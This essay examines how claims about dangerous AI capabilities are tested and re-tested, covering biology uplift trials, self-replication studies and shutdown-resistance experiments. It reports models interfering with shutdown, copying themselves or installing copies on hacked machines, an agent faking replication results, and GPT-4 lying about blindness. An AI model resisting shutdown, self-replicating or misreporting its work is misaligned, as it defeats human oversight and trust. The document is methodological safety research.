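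In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. These are meant to make a model harder to misuse and its weights, the numbers that define it, harder to steal (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional" because it could not clearly rule out the risks (quoted in Ho and Berg, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, 2025).

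Anthropic had asked whether it could show that Opus 4 was safe enough for weaker protections, and a trial with ten people per group can rarely show that. Its decision therefore does not mean the company found that the model could help a beginner build a weapon. If Anthropic had waited for proof of danger, the same uncertainty would have been a reason to do nothing.

In June 2025, OpenAI also expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the high-risk level in its own framework, Fortune (2025) reported. In a post on its website about preparing for future capabilities in biology, the company wrote that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological incident before deciding on safeguards.

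### Novices answering written questions

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. (Two of the researchers behind the 2023 MIT exercise worked for SecureBio, according to 1a3orn.) Ten people without scientific backgrounds switched between working with and without AI from one question to the next, so each could serve as their own control. Another 47 people who could program did longer tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

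Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts took four of the same tests using only the internet, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

The overall figure of 4.16 is probably a ratio of odds, not of scores, because Zhang and colleagues also say that in the most extreme case, performance on one test rose about fourfold, and an average should not exceed its most extreme case. If people without AI got 20% of the questions right, multiplying their odds by 4.16 would raise that to about 51%. That would still be a large uplift, roughly two and a half times as many correct answers.

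Much of the study's evidence comes from only ten people, and some participants had experience testing language models, so they may have used AI better than a typical novice. A few found published answers to two of the tests online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those tests early. These weaknesses don't seem serious enough to explain a gain that appeared on nearly all the tests.

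The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so a novice could have improved their score just by copying the model's answers. Copying would count as real uplift if an attacker needed only the answers. But because copying could raise scores, the result partly measures how well the models do on written tests, and shows less about what people can do with the answers.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

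The organisation Active Site tested how well people could do practical laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use AI. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that modelled parts of producing a virus. They had safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to choose their own materials. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

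The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and, once it came out in the final weeks, GPT-5.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

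Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With those rates, about 75 people per group would have been enough. When success is rare, a trial needs many more people. For 80% power with an ordinary two-sided test, the number in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

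where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates without and with AI. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 5% and 10%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 431.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group | Chance of detection with 76 in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 431 | 22% |
| 5% | 15% | 137 | 55% |
| 5% | 20% | 72 | 82% |

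A trial of Active Site's size would therefore miss a doubling from 5% to 10% nearly four times out of five. Hong and colleagues estimate that their trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, using a one-sided test and the slightly higher success rate they observed. On Active Site's schedule, a trial with 431 people per group would take about 134,000 hours of participants' time.

The secondary results are weak evidence of a modest benefit. AI users did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was on a basic skill, which 68.8% of the AI group mastered compared with 55.3% of the control group (p = 0.059). The gap was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session, but excluding everyone else can make randomly assigned groups less comparable.

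A statistical model that pooled the five tasks estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned analysis. They also recorded 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group at 21 of them. But anyone who completed a late step had also completed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward. The steps are therefore not independent of each other, and neither are Marcus's five tasks.

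### Why the written and laboratory results differ

The two 2026 studies used many of the same models, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain why one found a large uplift and the other found at most a modest one. Some of the gap may be due to chance, because the laboratory trial was too small to measure its main outcome precisely. The difference in tasks should also matter, because a novice can copy a correct answer onto a written test without understanding it, but in a laboratory has to carry it out, notice when something has gone wrong and work out why.

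Participants' behaviour in the laboratory fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. On one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners had trouble recognising the mistake. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner than those without it, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did.

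Poor use of the models may also have limited the AI group's success. About 40% of the group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. But on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this, people who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more successful.

Which result is more relevant depends on the attacker. The laboratory trial more closely matches the situation of a beginner working alone, although it left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one project. The written tests could be a better guide for someone who already has laboratory skills and may lack only knowledge. Both trials used models from around mid-2025, so neither measures the help that current models give, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

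A more informative trial doesn't have to be enormous. If about half the people without AI can complete a task, a trial needs about 115 people in each group to detect a given change in the odds of success, compared with 431 if only 5% can. Evaluators could also get more successes to compare by testing each stage of a hard project separately, as they can with the steps of a network attack.

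## Making the instructions unambiguous: claims that models copy themselves or resist shutdown

Unlike the biology trials, where the model advised people who did the work, some safety tests have the model act by itself. In these tests, researchers have reported that models copied themselves or interfered with attempts to switch them off. Such behaviour is much less alarming if the model was only following its instructions. A sceptic can check this by rewriting the instructions so that the behaviour could not count as following them, then running the test again. If the behaviour stops, the original instructions probably explain it.

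It also matters whether a claim is about ability or tendency. Ability is how often a model succeeds when it tries, and tendency is how often it tries:

rate of the behaviour = chance that the model attempts it × chance that an attempt succeeds.

A test that orders the model to do something makes it almost certain to try, so the test measures only ability. Most self-replication tests have given such orders, while the shutdown tests mainly measured the model's tendency to resist.

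### Models told to copy themselves

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported that two openly available models could replicate themselves. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in five of ten. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, told each model to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". They gave it a tool for typing commands, a folder containing its own files, and a machine powerful enough to run two copies. A trial counted as a success if a second copy was running separately, with the same functions as the first.

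Even with only ten trials, five successes imply a true success rate of at least about 19%, at 95% confidence, so the models could copy themselves when given that much help. The trials don't show whether models tend to do so unprompted, because these models were following an order. The team also described a case of "shutdown avoidance", but the team had written code instructing the system to copy itself when a shutdown signal arrived. In one failed trial, the system switched off the program running its own model because of a suspected technical conflict, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive. The paper nevertheless warns that such systems could "form an AI species and collude with each other against human beings".

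In a follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) made the task harder by having the model move its files to another device and install missing software. Eleven of 32 systems succeeded. Each system had ten trials, and one with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten about a third of the time, so a few of the other 21 may have had the ability too. The team also described cases in which a system working on something else came across a planned shutdown and copied itself without being told to. These cases are closer to a test of whether systems tend to copy themselves, but they don't show how often it happens.

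RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers much of what the Fudan team had supplied. Its 20 tasks include obtaining a model's weights, paying for computing power, copying the model onto it and keeping the copy running. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the latest scores, from summer 2025. On 11 of the tasks, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the best model of early 2023. The leading models were good at getting money and computing power, but struggled to copy a model onto the new machines and keep it there.

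Self-replication, like a network attack, succeeds only if every stage does, so the average success rate across stages can mislead. Success rates of 90%, 90%, 30% and 30% on four stages average 60%, but the chance of completing all four is about 7% if the stages are independent. The tasks were also simplified, and a real attempt would have to avoid detection. As of December 2025, the institute had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

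Models' ability to do this has since risen quickly. In May 2026 the safety group Palisade Research tested whether models could break into a series of computers and set up working copies on them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81%, compared with around 5% for Opus 4, a model from a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The computers were intentionally vulnerable, as Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports, and the researchers had ordered the models to attempt this. Claude has no access to its own weights, so it installed a copy of Qwen instead. That isn't self-replication by the Fudan team's definition, which requires a copy with the same functions. Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, quotes the scientists as saying that self-replication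 "is no longer hypothetical", which is a fair claim for open models in a weakly defended network.

### The same ability with different tendencies

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tried to measure models' tendency to replicate separately from their ability. They gave 21 models realistic jobs, such as keeping an overloaded online service fast, without mentioning replication. A model could add copies of the service to handle the load. Qwen2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both did so in all ten trials of the overload task, so a test of ability alone would have rated them equal. But Qwen made more copies than the job needed every time, and Claude never did.

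But adding copies of an overloaded service is ordinary maintenance, and adding too many may just be bad judgement. The researchers also ran a version that prohibited using more of the system's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had made too many copies in 60% of trials, stopped entirely, while Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning switched off, still made too many in 70% of trials, down from 100%. This is some evidence that Qwen3 follows prohibitions badly, but only weak evidence that it tends to proliferate, because the prohibition conflicted with the job of relieving the overload.

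### Two orders that conflict

The dispute about shutdown centres on a similar conflict. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), also working at Palisade, gave models simple maths problems and told them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When models were explicitly told to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still sometimes interfered, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied.

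Some readers objected that the models had received two incompatible orders, since they couldn't finish the problems if the computer shut down. Schlatter and colleagues responded by telling the models to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", but OpenAI's codex-mini still interfered in 47% of runs. They had also made other changes to the set-up that increased resistance, so the 47% isn't directly comparable with the first results.

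Rajamanoharan and Nanda then led a re-test, described in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They rebuilt the setting and changed the wording in stages. Their final version told the model that allowing shutdown took precedence over everything else and explained how to comply. Palisade later tested 13 models, and Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives the rates for the three he describes as the most capable.

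| Tester | Model | Instruction about shutdown | Runs without compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade, first tests | o3 | None | 79% |
| Palisade, first tests | codex-mini | Allow it, even with the task unfinished | 47% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 93% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Allow it | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini | It takes precedence, and how to comply | 0% |
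| Palisade, later tests | o3, GPT-5, Grok 4 | None | 88% to 95% |
| Palisade, later tests | GPT-5 | Allow it | 0% |
| Palisade, later tests | o3 | Allow it | 2% |
| Palisade, later tests | Grok 4 | Allow it | 72% |
| Palisade, later tests | Grok 4 | Allow it, even if it interferes with the task | 67% |
| Palisade, later tests | Grok 4 | It takes priority over any other instruction | 2% |

Palisade counted a run as a failure only if the model avoided the shutdown. Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance, including attempts to save work or hand in answers early, so its 93% is not a rate of sabotage. This stricter definition makes the results with no failures more convincing. Zero failures in 1,000 runs of Gemini rules out a true rate above about 0.3%, and zero in 500 runs of each OpenAI model rules out one above about 0.6%.

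Compliance stayed at 100% even when the prompt said that the model would be wiped and replaced. Google DeepMind also ran a version in which the shutdown came after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. This version is a negative control, like the repaired code in the tests of flaw-finding, because the shutdown could no longer interrupt the task.

The final wording changed what the prompt said about priority and also explained how to comply. Google DeepMind added the explanation because Gemini sometimes stopped acting, apparently as a way of accepting the shutdown. Palisade's clarified prompts, which dealt mainly with priority, worked less well in Google DeepMind's version of the test. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore have been confusion about how to comply.

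A commenter on Palisade's post got a similar result by telling the model it would earn points if the shutdown happened. In 100 runs per model, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown, and codex-mini avoided it once. The commenter had adjusted the wording using o4-mini and codex-mini, so o3's result is the least likely to reflect that tuning.

### What is still unexplained

Some of the prompts don't seem ambiguous. One told models to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task, which covers the situation they then faced, and Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Thorstad sees this as mostly a problem with one model out of 13, and cites the Google DeepMind result as evidence that clearer instructions remove it. But the three models Google DeepMind tested included o3 and not Grok 4, and o3's resistance had already fallen to 2% with a plain instruction in Palisade's later tests. Nobody has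 reported whether Google DeepMind's wording would have worked on Grok 4, where it was most needed.

Models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing orders, than when it was in the user's message. OpenAI trains its models to give developers' orders more weight, so resistance should have fallen, and Palisade has no explanation. *The Law of Stop* (2026), on the governance of AI agents, takes this as a sign that an instruction is only one of several influences on a model's behavior, however firmly a developer words it. More time to reason also more than doubled o4-mini's rate of interference but hardly changed the rate for most other models.

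Palisade also told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would "never run again". All the models it tested then resisted shutdown more. Schlatter and colleagues think the models probably recognised the scenario as fictional, which would make this weaker evidence of self-preservation. When the commenter added a similar line to the points-based prompt, no model avoided shutdown in more than two of 100 runs. Clear instructions were enough to override any preference for survival the models may have had.

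In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, the discussion turned to whether a survival instinct matters at all. One commenter pointed out that safety researchers have long predicted resistance without one, because a system that is switched off can't complete any task, an idea they call instrumental convergence. On that view, a model that blocks a shutdown to finish some maths problems is behaving as predicted, and a clearer prompt only outweighs that reasoning in one case. One of the researchers replied that the results could be explained by instruction-following and a narrow calculation about the current task, and are no evidence of a general tendency to avoid shutdown.

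The negative control can't settle this disagreement. A model that resisted only to finish the task has no reason to resist once it has submitted its answers, so both sides would expect it to comply. The control is still evidence against a strong wish to survive for its own sake. Researchers could learn more by training a goal into a model instead of writing it in the prompt, then giving the model one clear order to allow shutdown. If it still resisted, conflicting instructions couldn't be the explanation.

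Developers have replaced most of these models, so the rates don't describe current ones.

### Washoe and the water bird

The shutdown tests are part of a larger body of research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers collected such moments without working out how often apt combinations would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

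Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the institute that built RepliBench, see the same faults in research on scheming. One is reliance on anecdotes. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and falsely told him it was blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing. Another fault is the lack of proper controls. In a well-known study, models underperformed on tests after researchers told them to, so they may simply have been following instructions.

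They also object to words that imply beliefs and desires. A later example of such wording comes from coverage of a University of California study of models that acted to keep other models running. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting "something resembling AI solidarity", though they also offered the more mundane explanation that models copy patterns in human writing.

The complaint about anecdotes doesn't fit the shutdown tests well, because Palisade reported rates and published its transcripts, which Google DeepMind used to check its own version of the tests. The complaint about controls fits better. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless equivalent, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, the menacing interpretation isn't needed to explain the shutdown results,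 though inconsistency about an off switch would still be more dangerous.

The best reply to the critique is that rare behaviour in a contrived setting can still matter. Developers can't wait for a real emergency to find out whether a shutdown works, and a small failure rate adds up across many uses. If operators tried to shut down 10,000 agents under the conditions of Palisade's last test, Grok 4's 2% failure rate would mean about 200 failures. Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes can point to worst cases, but say that researchers still have to establish whether the behaviour recurs. They give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out, who may be mistaken the first time, though repeated bad calls suggest cheating.

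A contrived test can't give the failure rate in ordinary use. *The Law of Stop* likewise says the experiments show that such behaviour is possible, not that it is common. A prompt that produces resistance also means less if it was the hundredth researchers tried than if it was the second. For an off switch, though, developers need models to comply under any reasonable wording. Grok 4's 67% is enough to refute a claim that its compliance was that dependable, even if no user would write the same prompt.

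## Building sceptical re-tests into dangerous-capability evaluation

Most of the re-tests described so far came after publication, when other people had already repeated the claim. Developers and governments often can't wait that long for a re-test of a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help cause serious harm. A sceptic is therefore most useful before the result is published.

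### Cheap checks first

An evaluator can run the checks roughly from cheapest to most expensive, to avoid paying for a laboratory trial that only reveals a mistake already visible in a transcript.

| Check | Error it catches | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Read the transcripts | Leaked answers, broken tools, refusals, misunderstood instructions | A test program that sent the model the correct answers |
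| Rescore the saved outputs | Sudden jumps produced by the scoring rule | Exact-match scores in arithmetic |
| Run negative controls | False alarms and credit for doing nothing | Models that called repaired code vulnerable |
| Write new items | Memorised answers | GSM1k |
| Add a comparison group | Crediting AI with what people can do without it | Early studies of biological weapons |
| Commission an outside team | Assumptions and incentives that everyone in-house shares | The bar exam percentile |

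Transcripts can correct a result in either direction. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, describes how the CRUX project had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went on building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest went on monitoring its status. An estimate of the cost of flooding the store with spam would have been 40 times too high if it were based on the total. Transcripts can also show that an agent failed because it met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps bots off websites, rather than because the task was beyond it.

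The later checks, such as GSM1k's new questions or the laboratory trial in biology, cost much more. But passing the cheap checks isn't enough for an important result, because the first two reuse the original outputs. The evaluator should book an outside team first, even though it reports last, because the team needs time to arrange access.

The outside team's instructions also affect what it is likely to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine the developer's own work and may repeat its tests, from robustness assessments, which use different methods. A robustness assessment is more likely to expose an artifact.

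### An opponent for each kind of error

Evaluators can credit a model with an ability it lacks or miss one it has, and the same people rarely search equally hard for both errors. Someone who suspects an artifact may stop once they find a correction that lowers the score, while someone who suspects a hidden ability may stop once they find a prompt that raises it.

An organisation can appoint two teams to re-test capability results. One tries to show that a reported ability comes from a leaked answer, a lenient grader or a missing control. The other tries to get the model to succeed at tasks it reportedly can't do, using better tools, more attempts and a larger budget. The organisation would tend to publish false reassurance if it had only the first team, and false alarms if it had only the second.

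Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, did some of the checks on their own negative result that a second team would otherwise do. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Researchers who had worked on the original papers graded the results as conference reviewers would, and rejected both. Critics could blame the scaffold for these failures, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, and that model failed in many of the same ways.

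This makes a faulty scaffold a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out poor elicitation. The second agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, which left it only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The researchers had also put less work into that set-up. A team that wanted the agent to succeed would probably have fixed the budgeting and tried again. The researchers also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

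### Agreeing on the deciding test

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and agree in advance which results would count against each side. To test for a dangerous capability, they would need to agree on the checkpoint, tools, budget, number of attempts and scoring rule before anyone sees a result.

Suppose proponents of a claim expect a model to complete a simulated attack in 30% of attempts, and sceptics expect 5% at most. They could agree on 40 attempts, with six or more successes counting for the proponents. If the true rate is 5%, the sceptics would wrongly lose about 1.4% of the time. If it is 30%, the proponents would wrongly lose about 0.9% of the time. With ten attempts and a cutoff of two successes, those risks would be about 9% and 15%, and the losing side could reasonably blame luck.

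Psychologists already use adversarial collaboration. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026) describes two camps who used an AI tool to formalise their claims and structure the dispute. Their confidence in the main hypotheses converged once they saw the results. The study didn't include a comparison collaboration without the tool, so it doesn't show that the AI helped.

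Nobody seems to have run a full adversarial collaboration on a dangerous AI capability yet. Kirgis and colleagues came close in some respects. Before the runs, they collected predictions from twelve coauthors with varied views. They also disclosed that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Some predictions were clearly wrong. Nine of the eleven people who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents handled all the engineering.

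But the predictions couldn't settle the main dispute. The median forecast gave the agents a 30% chance of producing a paper that reviewers would at least weakly accept. If that chance applied to each paper independently, both would fail about half the time, so two rejections were hardly evidence against the forecast. The coauthors also hadn't agreed on what result would change their minds, and two-thirds of them thought a failure might be due to the scaffold.

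### How likely danger has to be

Even a well-designed re-test will usually leave some doubt, and someone still has to decide whether to take precautions. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M, while taking precautions has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Precautions are therefore worth taking when

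p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, precautions are justified when the probability that the claim is true exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. In the earlier Bayes example, a hostile re-test that failed to reproduce the result cut that probability from 30% to 12%. Sceptics would then have good reason to say that the claim is probably false, and the developer would still have good reason to take precautions.

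More failed re-tests can change the decision. The table uses the same hostile tester, who fails to confirm 30% of true claims and 95% of false ones, and assumes the re-tests are independent.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Threshold | Failed re-tests needed to get below it from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 17% | 1 |
| 20 times | 4.8% | 2 |
| 200 times | 0.5% | 4 |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.0001% | 12 |

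The last row shows why people object to this kind of reasoning. Anyone who wants a restriction can imagine a worse catastrophe until the threshold is too low for any realistic amount of testing to meet. Nobody is going to run twelve independent re-tests of one claim, and re-tests that share a method aren't independent.

The best answer is to apply the rule to a particular precaution instead of to the danger in general. Suppose a precaution costs K and would prevent a share r of a harm H. It is worth taking when

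p > K / (r × H).

If the harm is 21 times the cost of the precaution, and the precaution would prevent all the harm, the threshold is again about 5%. If the precaution would prevent only a tenth of the harm, because attackers could switch to another model, the threshold rises to about 48%. The cost K also has to include the risks the precaution creates, such as keeping a security tool from defenders. A large hypothetical catastrophe can therefore justify closer monitoring but not a ban that wouldn't prevent it.

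This doesn't fully answer the objection, because estimates of H for a rare catastrophe could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The rule is most useful for reversible precautions that do little harm if they prove unnecessary, where such an error is less likely to change the decision. Evaluators can also limit the temptation to pick convenient numbers by setting the estimated losses, and the results that would end the precaution, before the test. A developer shouldn't set them alone, since it bears much of the loss from a false alarm while other people would bear most of the harm from a miss.

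### What developers disclose

If a developer's report leaves out how it ran a test, readers can't judge how well it looked for either kind of error. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. Its 28 criteria cover the exact model version, the elicitation methods, the human comparison and any notable disagreements about the results. Developers should also state what result would have proved their conclusion wrong, and whether they recorded this in advance. The standard covers only reporting, so a bad evaluation could still score well if its report is thorough.

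*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM reporting standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports completely failed the same seven criteria. None gave example questions, a full account of elicitation or concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped write STREAM. The model reports came out before the standard, so these omissions don't show that the developers broke a commitment to follow it.

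OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers later required models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier format had probably reached their ceiling. A reader who saw only OpenAI's report could have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

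The Gemini report had no human scores for comparison. When Reed and colleagues added them, the model beat experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But on the virology test, the experts had answered a harder format than Gemini did, so that comparison favours the model.

Some details are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give these to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print its statement in the report. Readers then have to trust that body's judgement, but they at least know that someone outside the company has looked at the details.

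### Who gets to test, and for how long

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out what outside testers should get. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they meet their legal duties under the AI Act. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code's section on the most advanced models, requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff. Signatories must give these evaluators enough computing power and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal workings and a version with the fewest safeguards. For most risks, at least 20 business days is an appropriate testing period.

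A developer can go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when it searches early and finds nobody qualified, though it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty. The second is when the new model is about as safe as one already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks. A test at its ceiling could wrongly help a model qualify, as the tie between o3 and o1 illustrates, although the code has other conditions and requires a safety margin for measurement error.

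The code gives specific instructions on elicitation. Testers must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and engineers should look for bugs and refusals that lower scores. Artifacts that raise scores fall under a general requirement that tests be valid and reproducible. The code therefore gives more guidance on finding hidden abilities than on detecting false ones.

Access has often fallen well short of 20 days. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that two outside testers, the UK institute AISI and Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also cite METR and others on improvements in evaluations that gave testers more time and let them read the model's reasoning. They argue that deeper access reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. Deeper access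 also creates risks, since a tester could leak company secrets or misuse a model that lacks safeguards. RUSI's *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026) sets out such risks and possible controls for each type of access.

Outside testers also need access to the same checkpoint throughout. Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping a version available to them even after the developer replaces it, because otherwise nobody can repeat the test. The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview showed how easily people can compare results from different checkpoints that share a name. Testers can check for an unannounced change by recording the version's identifier and running the same small set of tasks on the first and last days.

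By late 2026 the rules had become stronger in Europe, but access elsewhere was uncertain. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to models, began on 2 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The next day, the White House said it had finalised a framework for testing advanced models. The framework is voluntary and covers hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). Sherri Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reported that the government hadn't disclosed the document, the metrics or the start date. The framework was still unreleased in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders couldn't check how the tests were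 scored.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute (AISI) would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. AISI continued to work on methods, and in October it published guidance on gaps in how developers evaluate models during training, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026).

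If companies can refuse access, testers have a reason not to upset them. This conflict of interest is less obvious than a competitor's, but it encourages leniency. Guaranteeing access and paying testers the same whatever they find would both reduce it. Competitors can still be useful critics if they publish their transcripts and let someone neutral judge the result.

### Can AI agents make re-tests cheap?

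Many claims are never re-tested because the people who could do it are expensive and busy. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a set of 310 tasks built to see whether AI agents could do some of this re-testing. Each task gives an agent a published paper with one results figure removed. The agent has an hour and a share of one graphics processor to produce the figure by running the experiment, usually on a smaller scale.

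The researchers also trained an agent called Faraday, a fairly small model that directs a much larger coding model. According to an AI judge, Faraday did better than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks from fields outside its training.

Some of the other agents produced the expected result without testing it. One paper describes a system that improves itself by searching through many modified versions of its own code. An agent asked to reproduce its results skipped the search and wrote an improved version by hand. Another paper tests whether skills that an agent learns while exploring help it with new tasks. In reproducing it, Claude gave the exploring agent a ready-made library of skills for solving those tasks. In both cases the resulting figure would look like a confirmation, though the replicating agent hadn't tested the paper's main claim. Falck and colleagues picked these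 examples from the runs where Faraday's lead was largest, so they don't show how often this happens.

A replicator that fakes confirmations adds almost no information. If it confirms 70% of true claims and 60% of false ones, a confirmation raises the probability that a claim is true from 30% to only 33%.

The scoring in Replica also favours confirmation. The judge gives marks for scientific integrity and a faithful experiment, but also for how closely the new figure matches the original and how well it supports the paper's claim. An agent that showed the claim to be false could lose marks on two of the five criteria. This is reasonable for training an agent on well-known papers whose results are probably right, but a hostile re-test needs scoring that rewards a sound refutation as much as a sound confirmation.

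The judge isn't yet reliable enough to replace people. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, its agreement with human experts was 0.19, while agreement between two humans was 0.30. The researchers had chosen tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed, so agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks. The judge was more consistent with itself, at 0.66, but that doesn't show its rankings are right, because it could be repeating the same mistake.

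Failed replications by agents are also weak evidence. Falck and colleagues say that Faraday failed to replicate several results they were confident were sound, and they don't treat its failures as signs of a flawed paper. In the CRUX study, the agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the negative results as substantial findings. An agent that re-tested a dangerous capability in this way could report that the capability was absent after barely trying to elicit it.

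For now, agents are better suited to the simpler checks, where a person can quickly confirm what they find. They can search thousands of transcripts for leaked answers or rescore outputs under several rules. Before relying on an agent for full re-tests, evaluators could give it a mix of sound studies and studies with planted faults, without saying which are which. They could then judge how much weight to give its verdicts from the share of each kind that it confirms.
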